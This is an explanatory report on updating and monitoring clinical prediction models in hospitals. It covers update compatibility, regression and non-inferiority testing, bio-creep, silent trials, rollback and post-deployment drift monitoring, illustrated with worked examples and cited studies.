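Clinicians who use a model for months learn where it tends to be right. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed that an update can make a model more accurate but make people and the model perform worse together, if users can no longer tell when to trust it. Hatherley (2025) reports in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that performance eventually returned to its earlier level as users adjusted.

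For example, suppose a doctor uses a model to help assess 80 medical patients and 20 surgical patients. The doctor follows the model for medical patients. The doctor has learned that it is unreliable for surgical patients, so ignores it for them and gets 16 of the 20 right.

| Correct assessments | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Model, 80 medical patients | 76 | 72 |
| Model, 20 surgical patients | 10 | 19 |
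| Model alone, all 100 | 86 | 91 |
| Doctor and model together | 92 | 88 |

The updated model gets five more patients right, but the doctor and model together get four fewer right. The update helps most with surgical patients, for whom the doctor ignores the model, and introduces errors among medical patients, for whom the doctor relies on it. If the doctor learns to follow the new version for every patient, the combined total rises to 91, one fewer than before the update.

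Users may not notice an update or become more cautious after a bad one. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) reports that people using facial recognition to identify historical photographs had difficulty noticing model updates. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a model after an update had made it worse.

### Measuring compatibility

Bansal and colleagues proposed a score for how much of a model's correct behaviour survives an update:

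compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

In the four-patient example, the old version is right about A and D. Of those two, the new version is still right only about D, so the score is 1/2. The score depends on the alert threshold, so two versions that rank patients identically can still have a low score if the hospital sets the new threshold badly.

Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, developed a version for models that rank patients by risk. It looks at pairs of patients, one with the outcome and one without:

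rank-based compatibility = pairs both versions rank correctly / pairs the old version ranks correctly

The old version in the example ranks A above C, A above D and B above D. The new version preserves the last two, so the score is 2/3. That is as low as it can go for two models with an AUROC of 0.75, because when the new AUROC is at least as high as the old one (and both are above 0.5), the minimum is

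(old AUROC + new AUROC − 1) / old AUROC

If the old and new versions both have an AUROC of 0.86, the new version could still misrank up to 16% of the pairs of patients that the old one ranked correctly.

A better model can also lose some of its earlier correct rankings. Ötles and colleagues give an example with 11 patients and 30 pairs, in which the old version ranks 26 pairs correctly and the new one 28. The new version corrects three pairs but reverses one that was right, so it keeps 25 of the 26 correct rankings, a rank-based compatibility of 0.96.

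They then built compatibility into training by adding a penalty for losing correct rankings. Using intensive care records, they trained logistic regression models to predict death in hospital, with 1,000 patients for the original model and 5,000 for the update. They repeated the experiment 40 times. At one setting of the penalty, compatibility was 0.966, compared with 0.947 for the best ordinary updates, so the share of correct rankings lost was about a third lower with the penalty. The AUROC was 0.009 lower. That difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval included a loss of up to 0.030, so the penalty may still have reduced the AUROC.

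Ötles and colleagues recommend Bansal's score for alerts with a fixed threshold and their own for decisions such as hospital admission, where the threshold can vary with the number of patients waiting. They did not test whether clinicians work better with a more compatible model. Neither score accounts for errors that users have learned to expect. In the example with the doctor, an update that corrected errors only for surgical patients would have perfect compatibility, but the doctor would not benefit until they stopped ignoring the model for those patients.

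### When clinicians can't tell what changed

Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases in which expert users can't tell why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. For example, a doctor accepts a model's diagnosis of a patient. After an update, the model gives a different diagnosis for a second patient who is the same in every relevant respect. The update may have corrected an old error or introduced a new one, but a busy doctor may assume that the newer version is right.

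The same confusion can arise when a doctor works at two hospitals that have updated their copies of a model separately. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* argues that such differences make it harder for clinicians to decide how much weight to give a model's output.

One objection is that this holds models to a double standard, since human experts' advice and clinical guidelines also change, often without doctors knowing why. Hatherley replies that a doctor can ask a colleague to explain a change of mind, while a small update can alter a model's behaviour in ways nobody can question. A model can also affect far more patients than one expert. The comparison with guidelines is harder to dismiss because they also affect many patients, although doctors can at least read a new guideline.

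Common explanation tools don't solve the problem, because they explain only the current version. Explanations that compare two versions would be more useful, but Hatherley warns that they would only approximate the real reasons. Hatherley favours interpretable models, whose workings users can follow, at least until better methods exist. With logistic regression, a hospital can list the old and new coefficients and show which input moved a patient's score. This explains a flip but doesn't show which version is right. Using logistic regression doesn't prevent flips either, since the models that Riley and Bilionis tested were logistic regressions.

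### Notices, training and version labels

The American College of Surgeons' surgical risk calculator already displays a banner about recent updates, according to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*. Hatherley doubts that general "update cards" listing changes in performance would help with a particular patient, and warns that frequent cards could overload clinicians. Overload is less of a concern for models that rarely change, like most of the AI devices in Wu and colleagues' review.

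Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, propose telling users only about changes large enough to affect how they should rely on the model. The developer tracks a set of measurements and notifies users when these differ from their values at first deployment by more than a set limit. Comparing with the first deployment prevents small changes from adding up unnoticed. If the limit was five percentage points and sensitivity in elderly patients fell by three points in each of two updates, neither fall alone would trigger a notice, but the total of six points would.

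In one hypothetical example, a model advises whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. After new scanner software changes the images, the developer retrains the model, and its overall performance improves slightly. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. A short banner would tell doctors that advice for patients over 75 may differ and link to details, while managers and auditors would get fuller records. This works only if the developer measures performance in that age group or how often the model's advice for it changes. If the developer tracked only overall AUROC, the change would probably fall below the limit for alerting doctors.

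Training could make a notice more useful by showing clinicians where the new version tends to fail. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people who received short descriptions of a model's behaviour were quicker to learn when to overrule it in tasks with reviews and bird photographs. The researchers suggest giving users new descriptions after updates. Changing the explanations that accompany a model's advice may have less effect. Wang and Yin (2023) found in *Watch Out for Updates* that such changes affected people's trust and satisfaction but not how often they followed the advice.

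A notice can also do harm if it reassures people about a bad update. *Assessing Policy Updates* cites evidence that simply telling users about an update can help restore their trust after a failure, but that trust is justified only if the update fixed the problem. A version label next to each score would be more neutral. It would let a doctor who sees an unexpected change check whether the model changed that day, and would help incident investigators identify the version in use.

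If the hospital shows the notice only with an alert, the doctor treating patient A won't see it, because the new version no longer triggers an alert for A. The hospital would have to inform staff separately, before the update goes live.

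## How can an update be tested before it goes live?

Before an update goes live, a hospital or vendor can run the old and new versions on the same stored records and compare the results. These records can include patients who are rare at the moment, such as influenza patients in summer. The hospital or vendor can then run the new version on current patients, without showing clinicians the scores, to check whether it works with the hospital's live data.

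### A regression test

Software engineers use the term regression testing for checking that a new version still does what the old one did acceptably. (It has nothing to do with regression models.) For a clinical prediction model, the team can proceed in six steps:

1. List the earlier tasks, meaning every hospital, outcome, patient group and period that the model must still handle.
2. Set aside a fixed test set for each task, using patients who never appear in the training data.
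3. Choose the new version's alert threshold on other patients, then leave it alone.
4. Run both versions on every test set.
5. Compare sensitivity, PPV and calibration at the thresholds in use, and count negative flips (patients the old version got right and the new one gets wrong).
6. Release the update only if it meets limits that the team wrote down before seeing the results.

Fixed test sets allow fair comparisons between versions over several years, because no version can look better just by being tested on easier patients. One small test set can be unrepresentative, so Bilionis and colleagues repeated their fixed test of the diabetes model with different random tenths of the patients.

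The team also has to use the same definition of the outcome for both versions. When Dutta and colleagues tested one sepsis model against three standard definitions of sepsis, its AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94. A vendor that switched definitions between versions could therefore report a gain of 0.09 without changing the model. The mix of patients also affects the AUROC. About two thirds of the hospital visits in that study were emergency department visits that ended without admission, and few of those patients had sepsis. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUROC was only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. These admitted patients need their own test set, because the easier cases could hide a drop in the model's performance on them.

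Some patients may get a score from only one version. Epic advises hospitals to ignore its second sepsis model's scores during a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. When Wong and colleagues compared the two versions, they left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. This kept the comparison consistent, but the first version had no such restriction, so the results don't show whether it caught some of those patients. In a regression test, a sepsis patient whom the old version flagged and the new one can't score should count as a negative flip.

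### Non-inferiority limits

A small test set can miss a real loss, so finding no significant difference between two versions doesn't show that the new one is safe. In a non-inferiority test, the team chooses the largest loss it would accept, called the margin, and approves the update only if the confidence interval for the change rules out a larger loss. With a margin of five percentage points, an interval from −3 to +4 passes, but one from −8 to +4 fails because the true loss could be as large as eight points.

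Running both versions on the same patients makes the test much more precise, because only the patients on whom they disagree affect the result. Among n patients with sepsis, suppose the new version catches b whom the old one missed and misses c whom the old one caught. Then

change in sensitivity = (b − c) / n

95% interval = change ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose both versions catch 80% of sepsis cases and disagree on 10%. If the team tests both on the same patients, it needs about 310 patients with sepsis to have an 80% chance of passing with a five-point margin. Testing the versions on different patients would require about 1,000 for each.

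The next table shows an invented update tested on stored sepsis cases from three hospitals. The old version caught 80% of cases at each.

| Hospital | Sepsis cases | Newly caught | Newly missed | New sensitivity | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large academic | 600 | 42 | 18 | 84% | +4.0 (+1.5 to +6.5) |
| Community | 300 | 15 | 12 | 81% | +1.0 (−2.4 to +4.4) |
| Small rural | 100 | 3 | 15 | 68% | −12.0 (−20.0 to −4.0) |
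| All three | 1,000 | 60 | 45 | 81.5% | +1.5 (−0.5 to +3.5) |

With a five-point margin, the update passes overall and at the two larger hospitals but fails at the rural one, so a team that checked only the overall result in the bottom row would have released it at all three hospitals.

A hospital can also fail the test simply because it has too few cases. If the rural hospital had nine newly caught patients and nine newly missed ones, its sensitivity would be unchanged, but the interval would run from −8.3 to +8.3. The team could then add cases from earlier years, keep the old version at that hospital, or ask clinicians to review each of the nine new misses.

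Each additional test set also makes a good update less likely to pass. If the new version is as good as the old one on ten independent test sets and has an 80% chance of passing each, its chance of passing all ten is 11%. The team may therefore want to apply strict limits only to the earlier tasks where a loss would be most dangerous, and treat poor results on the others as a reason to investigate.

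### How small losses add up

Even if the loss of performance allowed at each update is small enough to be safe, the losses can add up to an unsafe one. If each version may have an AUROC 0.01 lower than the version before it, ten updates can take a model from 0.85 to 0.75 even though every one of them passed. Statisticians call the same problem in drug trials bio-creep. It can happen when researchers repeatedly show that a new drug is not much worse than the last one.

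In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated bio-creep in medical software. They counted an update as acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than five points and at least one rose. They varied which earlier versions an update had to be compared with.

In one simulation, every proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated from one version to the next. Each update looked like a trade-off on its own, but two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the average sensitivity of the final approved version over 50 runs.

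| Rule for approving a new version | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never approve an update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each new version only with the previous one let the model decline step by step. Comparing it only with the original prevented this, but once the model had improved, the original was such a low standard that versions much worse than the current one could pass. Comparing it with every approved version avoided both problems. This rule also made the individual tests stricter, which limited mistaken approvals to an average of 0.2 over a window of 15 rounds.

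Stricter tests delay good updates as well as bad ones. In a third simulation, the developer started with a model trained on only 20 patients and retrained it as data accumulated. Sensitivity ended at about 95% both under the strict rule and when every update went live immediately, but its average over the whole period was 82.5% with the rule and 92.2% without it. Each update would probably improve an established sepsis model less, so delaying it would do patients less harm.

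These rules also rely on patients staying much the same. When Feng, Emerson and Simon varied which of two versions was better from one period to the next, the strict rule did slightly worse than never updating, with an average sensitivity of 69% against 71%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that such protection against bio-creep holds only if the data keep the same distribution, but hospitals often update a model because their data have changed. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that experts could review a model thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic rule approving updates in between.

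### Test sets that age or get used too often

A fixed test set gradually stops resembling current patients. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a model that used chest X-rays to predict which patients would get worse within four days. Patients got worse after 20.3% of the exams in the stored test set, but after only 10.1% of the 375 exams on which the hospital silently ran an early version in May and June 2020. At the lower rate, a larger share of alerts would be false, so the positive predictive value (PPV) measured on the stored test set would be too high.

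The team should add recent test sets but keep each old one until clinicians decide that the model no longer needs to perform the task it tests.

Reusing a test set can also mislead developers, because the version that scores best out of many may just happen to suit the patients in that set. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), some of them from the FDA, simulated a developer who deliberately exploited this. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer tested 50 changes on the same 100 patients and, whenever one passed, changed the model further in the same direction.

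When each change was judged by an ordinary statistical test, at least one worse model was approved in 75% of runs. By the end, the AUROC had risen by at least 0.02 according to the tests, but it had really fallen by 0.025 on average. Real developers rarely try this hard to fit the test data, but they can fit it by accident if they adjust a model after every result.

The researchers propose telling the developer only whether each version passed, and making the tests stricter to allow for repeated attempts. Even a pass or fail gives the developer some information. If the developer chooses each new version based on all the earlier results, 15 tests could involve any of 32,767 different versions. Dividing the permitted error rate equally among all of them makes approval very difficult. More efficient methods transfer an approved version's share of the error rate to later tests, and account for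 successive versions tending to be similar.

In a simulation where most updates were beneficial, equal division approved an average of two updates and ended with an AUROC of 0.75, while the best method approved 5.5 and ended with 0.80. The methods ranked in the same order, with smaller differences, when the researchers updated a tree model that predicted low blood pressure in intensive care. To pass that test, a new version needed a higher AUROC and an average predicted risk within five percentage points of the observed rate. A five-point limit would be far too loose for sepsis, which affected about 3% of hospital visits in Dutta and colleagues' study.

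A developer who is told only whether an update passed also lacks information needed to fix it, such as which hospital it failed at. One compromise is to keep two sets of test patients. The developer can study the first freely, while a separate team holds the second and uses it only for the final decision.

### Silent trials

Testing on stored records can't show whether a model will receive the right data when it goes live. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure of this kind at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The hospital's model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery for a blockage. On stored images its AUROC was 0.90. In a silent trial from August to December 2020 it was 0.50, no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney as blocked.

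The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had blockages on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.84 without any change to the model, or to 0.85 with age and side included.

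The researchers then retrained the model on both sets of patients and ran a second silent trial, in which the version with age and side reached an AUROC of 0.91. When they broke the results down by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal area, its sensitivity was at least 95% in every subgroup that included blocked kidneys. But they tested the retrained model only on new patients. A regression test would also have required running the original and retrained models on held-out patients from the original period.

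Silent trials can also expose faults in how a team built its stored test set. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a medical record system, gives the example of a test set that excludes patients based on information that only became available after the time of the prediction. In live use, the model has to score those patients too.

According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, Duke University's health innovation institute tests a model on stored records, then where possible on more recent patients and on patients from community hospitals, before running a silent trial in the live record system. Besides accuracy, the institute measures the number of alerts per shift and the time each takes to evaluate. These measures would also be useful for updates, since a new version could catch more sepsis but produce more alerts than nurses can handle.

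A silent trial can only test a model on the patients who arrive during the trial. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London of a model that predicted how long children with heart conditions would stay. Researchers checked the model monthly, on a total of 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024. At about 175 admissions a month, a group that made up 5% of patients would have contributed about nine a month. The trial also included no admissions from July to December. A hospital still needs stored test sets for rare or seasonal groups.

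When a hospital silently tests an update, the old version normally continues to trigger alerts. If treatment then prevents the event that the old version correctly predicted, the alert can look false in the recorded outcomes. Clinicians should therefore review the patients whom only the old version flagged, instead of relying on those outcomes.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reports that silent testing has received less attention than building models or running clinical trials. The head of Project CANAIRI, which is developing guidance on silent trials, would like them to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

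### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, an update goes live at one hospital or ward first, and the team checks the results before extending it. Epic's second sepsis model reached the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study at different times between August 2023 and November 2024, although the study doesn't describe this as a planned staged release. Their results show that success at the first site doesn't guarantee success at the next. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, one alert in four was correct at Emory but only about one in eight at Michigan. Michigan also needed a much lower threshold to catch that share, so it would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold.

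Releasing an update first at a large hospital provides enough cases for a quick check, but in the invented example above, that check would have shown only an improvement. The team could release that update at the academic and community hospitals and keep the old version at the rural one, but it would then have to maintain both versions and make sure that staff who work at more than one site know which version each site uses.

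While a hospital introduces an update, it can keep the old version running in the background. All four health systems did this with Epic's first model, silently calculating its scores after the second model took over the alerts. This lets a team count flips on current patients and keeps the old version ready if the hospital needs to return to it (a rollback).

For a rollback to work, the hospital needs a record of everything that made up the old version. Storing the model's parameters isn't enough, because in the Toronto case a change of file format alone made the model useless. The record should also include the software that prepares the inputs, the alert threshold, the test results, and the dates when each hospital used each version. Even researchers often omit the version number. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 35 of 131 studies of eye-imaging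 devices reported which version they had tested.

The team should decide before release what would trigger a rollback to the old version and who can order one outside office hours. It also needs to test the old version on recent data, since the shift that prompted the update may have made it unsafe. If neither version is safe, the hospital may have to switch the alerts off, as one hospital did with its sepsis model early in the pandemic. Feng and colleagues, who propose hospital units to maintain AI models, discuss suspending a model whose performance has dropped substantially, but they don't describe a hospital that returned to an earlier version.

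### When the vendor controls the model

A hospital can run a regression test without access to a model's parameters or training data, using the scores that both versions give to the same patients and its own records of what happened to them. Wong and colleagues evaluated Epic's proprietary models this way.

The vendor's results are useful but can't replace a hospital's own test. Epic told the researchers that its second model had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three test sites, which was within the range they found at four others. But Michigan and Emory could not have learned from those figures that they needed such different thresholds. The first model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several other conditions, according to a nine-hospital study described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital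 with an unusual mix of patients therefore has the most reason to run its own test.

Vendors also have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products. Feng and colleagues consider leaving all monitoring and updating to the vendor, which has data from many hospitals, or to the hospital, which can choose the measures that matter most to it. They think the two will most likely share the work, with hospitals making local adjustments and vendors developing larger updates. A hospital could test each update on a set of patient records that the vendor never sees and tell the vendor only whether the update passed.

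Small hospitals could combine their results without sharing patient records. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study each analysed their own data and pooled only the results. Six rural hospitals with 50 sepsis cases a year each could collect 300 in a year, close to the 310 needed in the earlier calculation. Each hospital would still have to check its own count of negative flips, because a loss at one hospital might not show in the pooled figure.

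If the vendor switches off the old version on the day the new one arrives, the hospital can compare the new version only with old scores for different patients. This comparison needs about 1,000 sepsis cases for each version and can't separate the effect of the update from a change in the patients. A hospital can avoid this by asking in its contract for advance notice of updates and a period in which both versions run.

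A hospital can also ask for the right to postpone an update. Epic's two sepsis models have been in use side by side for years, so a vendor can support more than one version. But a health system that waited for conclusive results from a small site before adopting Epic's second model would have kept the first, worse model running everywhere else, unless it could update its hospitals separately.

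## How are models monitored after release, and would that reveal forgetting?

After release, a hospital can monitor a model by comparing its predictions with what happened to the patients, or by monitoring its inputs and outputs without waiting for outcomes. Comparing predictions with outcomes can reveal forgetting, but only if the hospital tracks performance on each earlier task separately and keeps comparing the new version's results with the old version's. Monitoring the inputs alone can't reveal forgetting, because patients' data are the same whichever version of the model is running.

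### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Every model makes some errors, so a team needs a way to tell an unlucky month from a real decline. Feng and colleagues recommend control charts, which manufacturers developed to check industrial processes and hospitals already use in quality control. A control chart plots a figure over time, such as the share of sepsis cases the model missed, with limits that mark the figure's normal range. When the figure crosses a limit, the team looks for a cause.

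A chart that treats each month separately can take a long time to show a small but lasting change. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart carries the evidence forward from one patient to the next:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the error for patient t, and k is an allowance that the team sets between the normal average error and the average it wants to detect. While the model performs normally, the average error is below k and the sum keeps returning to zero. If errors become more common, the sum climbs, and the team investigates when the sum reaches a chosen limit.

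At the rural site in the earlier example, an update raised the share of missed sepsis cases from 20% to 50%. If x is 3 for a missed case and 0 for a caught one, its average is 0.6 before the update and 1.5 after it. With k set to 1, each missed case adds 2 to the sum and each caught case subtracts 1. If the updated model misses cases 1, 3, 6, 7, 9 and 10, the sum after each case is 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 6, 8. With a limit of 8, the alarm goes off at the tenth case.

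On average, this chart would take about 14 cases to detect the loss, or just over three months at 50 cases a year. While the model was performing normally, the chart would give a false alarm about once every 250 cases, or once in five years. Smaller losses take longer to detect. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, the chart would need about 55 cases on average, or more than a year.

The same chart for the whole health system would show an improvement, because the update reduced the overall share of missed cases from 20% to 17.7%. The team needs a separate chart for each earlier task, but more charts produce more false alarms. With 20 sites that each have 50 cases a year, a limit of 8 would produce about four false alarms a year. Raising the limit to 10 would cut that to between one and two, but the chart would need about 18 cases to detect the loss at the rural site.

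Monitoring can detect a change much faster when it affects every patient than when it affects only a few. Feng and colleagues simulated a model that forecasts blood pressure, with one new patient at each time point. At time 30 they changed the relationship between the inputs and later blood pressure, and the chart of prediction errors crossed its limit at time 35. If the change had affected only one patient in 20, those five time points would probably not have included an affected patient.

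These charts work better with a measure that a team can record for each patient, such as prediction error, than with AUROC, which a team can calculate only for a batch of patients. At 50 sepsis cases a year, a monthly batch from the rural site would contain about four cases, far too few for a useful AUROC.

An alarm also doesn't show why performance fell. Feng and colleagues suggest drawing a cause-and-effect diagram of the possible reasons, such as a change in the patients, in how common the outcome is, or in how the inputs relate to it. For a recently updated model, the diagram should include the update itself, which the team can check by running the old version on the same patients.

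These charts are also affected by late outcomes and by treatment that prevents the predicted event. To shorten the wait, Feng and colleagues propose monitoring a substitute outcome that arrives sooner, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. This would reveal forgetting only if the update had also damaged the model's ability to predict the earlier outcome. If an update in April made a model worse for influenza, the influenza chart would stay flat until the next winter.

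### Watching inputs and outputs

A team that can't wait for outcomes can monitor the data going into the model. It might chart one input, such as average blood pressure, or use a statistical test to compare all the inputs of recent patients with those of a reference group. This can warn the team, before outcomes are known, that a locked model is receiving unfamiliar data.

An input test covers changes in the data and the model's surroundings, but it cannot detect a change in the model itself. If a hospital installs an update overnight that halves the model's sensitivity for influenza patients, the patients admitted the next morning will have the same ages, temperatures and blood results as they would have had without the update, so the test will find nothing. Guan and colleagues distinguish causes of decline in the data from causes in the model, and *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning* (2026),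 a law article, similarly discusses changes in a system's surroundings separately from changes in the AI.

This becomes a serious gap if the hospital uses the input test to decide whether to check performance at all. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose testing first for a change in the data and testing for a drop in performance only if there is one. For a locked model this saves work, because outcomes are expensive to collect. After an update, however, patients may be much the same as before, so the procedure would stop at the first test and nobody would check whether the new version had become worse. A hospital that follows this approach should run the performance test after every update, even if the data have not changed.

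Dolin and colleagues also describe a performance test better suited to finding a hidden loss. It marks each prediction as right or wrong, then checks whether the pattern of errors across different kinds of patients has changed. If an update corrected errors at a large hospital and introduced them at a small one, the pattern would change even if average accuracy stayed the same. The test needs outcomes from both periods, and it needs more patients as the number of characteristics grows. It can detect a change without identifying the affected group, which the researchers list as an unsolved problem.

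An update can change a model's outputs but not its inputs. A hospital can count alerts or track the average score without knowing any outcomes, but a dangerous loss may barely change the number of alerts. Suppose 14.5% of alerts at the rural site are correct, as in the Boston trial of Epic's model. Before the update, the site would get about 276 alerts a year, 40 of them for patients with sepsis. If the update causes 15 more missed cases and doesn't affect false alarms, the total drops to 261. Chance alone would change the yearly count by 15 or more in over a third of years.

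### Resetting the baseline

Updates are often meant to change a model's scores. A monitor still set for the old scores may then raise constant alarms, so the team may recalculate the normal range from the new version's first few months. This is sensible when the monitor tracks how many alerts the model issues, since the hospital has no reason to keep that number exactly the same.

Resetting the baseline of an error chart can hide the loss. If the team at the rural site accepted the 50% of cases missed after the update as normal, it would have to raise the allowance, k, to stop the alarms. Increasing k from 1 to 2 would make the sum tend to fall by 0.5 with each new case instead of rising by 0.5. The alarm would then sound only if the model became even worse.

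The team can avoid this by keeping the old version's performance on each earlier task as a fixed minimum. Dolin and colleagues describe such a test, which compares current performance with a set standard instead of a recent average. The team would have to apply the standard to the rural site separately, because the model would still pass across the health system as a whole. They should also keep the same standard through later updates to prevent bio-creep.

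The choice of reference patients for an input test also matters, and resetting the reference group after an update can help. Suppose a team updates a model on a year of data with almost no influenza and uses the same year as the reference group. When influenza returns, the test should detect a shift, alerting the team that the model is receiving patients largely missing from the update. If the reference group still included earlier influenza seasons, these patients would look normal, even though the updated model could no longer assess them well. Even with the reset, the warning would come only after influenza patients had begun to arrive, and only if there were enough of them to affect the test. The test would also give no warning about a group like the rural patients, who were present throughout.

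### Shift detection at seven Toronto hospitals

Subasri and colleagues tested an input monitor and then used it to decide when to update a model. They used records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. A neural network predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, using 91 inputs such as laboratory tests, blood transfusions and imaging reports. They trained the network on patients from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use on patients from 2019 and 2020.

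Their detector starts with a network trained on the reference patients. It uses that network's predicted probabilities to condense each patient's many inputs into a few numbers, then measures the distance between the reference patients and a group of recent ones. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which in its usual form is

MMD² = average similarity between two reference patients + average similarity between two recent patients − 2 × average similarity between a reference patient and a recent one

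If the groups are alike, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. A statistical test then checks whether the distance is larger than chance would explain. The researchers chose this combination after trying several detectors on data they had altered by adding random noise or swapping inputs.

The detector doesn't need recent patients' outcomes. It uses predictions as a summary of the inputs. If the network inside the detector stays fixed, it summarizes inputs the same way before and after the hospital updates the model in use.

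Besides the shifts in BNP and D-dimer testing described earlier, the detector detected a difference between patients under 65 and the reference group, which was larger for younger patients. Patients who came from nursing homes or other acute care hospitals also differed, while men and women did not. The detector showed no shift when the researchers tested the pandemic period as a whole, but with a 14-day moving window it showed one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

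Some of these shifts reduced the model's performance far more for some patient groups than for others. After the change in BNP testing, its AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases and by 0.23 for those with mental, behavioural or neurodevelopmental disorders. After the change in D-dimer testing, it fell by 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases and by 0.09 for those with circulatory diseases. The alarm could not have shown which patients were at risk, so hospital staff would still have had to compare predictions with outcomes for each group.

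In a simulation, the researchers then updated the model whenever the detector found a shift, which worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best results came from updating every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data and testing 1,000 hospital stays at a time for a shift. They used all recent patients because this worked better than using only those with a correct prediction or only those predicted to die.

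Longer training led to catastrophic forgetting and to overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of the latest patients that don't hold for others. Stopping early would also have helped in the one-parameter example. The main article doesn't report how much the model forgot, so it supports short updates but doesn't show how much forgetting they prevent.

It does report a gain in AUROC of 0.44 over the locked model during the pandemic, but that number is hard to believe. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the locked model's would have been at most 0.56, barely better than chance. The original model had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 in the five diagnostic groups the article describes. Updating may well have helped, but probably by much less than that.

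A separate experiment shows more clearly how held-out test sets could reveal a loss on an earlier task. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on increasing amounts of data from community hospitals, it became steadily worse at academic hospitals. They found this loss because they had kept a held-out test set for every hospital. An input monitor at the academic hospitals would have detected nothing, because their patients had not changed. Training on all seven hospitals' data instead raised the average AUROC by 0.04 at both types of hospital.

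The updating simulation, by contrast, tracked performance on a moving two-week window of current patients. This would reveal forgetting only for the kinds of patients admitted in those two weeks. A hospital that adopted this system would also need to test the model on earlier patients after each automatic update, and be able to reject any version that failed.

### Comparing one model with five others

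A hospital that buys a model usually can't see how it works. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes the Ensemble Monitoring Model, a method developed at Stanford that needs only the monitored model's outputs. The researchers trained five other models of various designs to find brain bleeds on scans, the same task as the model they were monitoring. For each scan, the software calculates the share of the five that agree with the monitored model. When few agree, a radiologist can take a closer look or ask a colleague.

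The researchers tested this on nearly 3,000 scans. When the main model reported a bleed, warnings about low agreement improved accuracy whether bleeds were common or rare. When it reported no bleed, the warnings improved accuracy modestly if bleeds were common. If bleeds were rare, the main model was already right about most of these scans, and false warnings often did more harm than good.

This method could independently check an update. If the vendor changes the main model while the hospital leaves the other five alone, a sudden drop in agreement must come from the update or from a change in the scans. The hospital could tell which by running both versions on stored scans. If it no longer had the old version, it could compare the new version's agreement on those scans with the figures it had recorded earlier. If agreement fell from, say, 95% to 80% for patients over 80 and stayed the same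 for everyone else, the team would know to review the older patients' scans.

Fang and colleagues did not report testing the method on an updated model, and it could mislead a team. An improved model may disagree with the other five because it finds bleeds that they miss. A model that has forgotten how to find some bleeds will wrongly report those scans as clear, and when bleeds were rare, warnings about scans reported as clear were the least useful. A team could avoid this problem by charting average agreement in each group of patients instead of reacting to every warning.

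The five models must also perform well on the earlier task. The method's performance varied with patients' gender, age and race, probably in part because the training data included too few patients from some groups, so it might be weakest for the small groups that most need protection. Retraining the five models on the same new data as the main model could make them lose accuracy on the same patients, and the five models might then agree on the wrong answer.

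Cost is another obstacle, since each new use needs its own labelled scans. It may not need a huge number, because performance improved little after the researchers had used about a quarter of their training data. Four or five extra models worked best.

### What hospitals do in practice

Few hospitals seem to monitor their models thoroughly. *Scaling AI Monitoring in Clinical Care*, the outline of an American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) conference panel, states that few health systems have robust processes for continuous monitoring. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) considers most health systems "not yet staffed or funded" to monitor models comprehensively. Both are expert judgements, not survey results. They also concern monitoring in general, and even fewer hospitals are likely to retest a model on its earlier tasks after an update.

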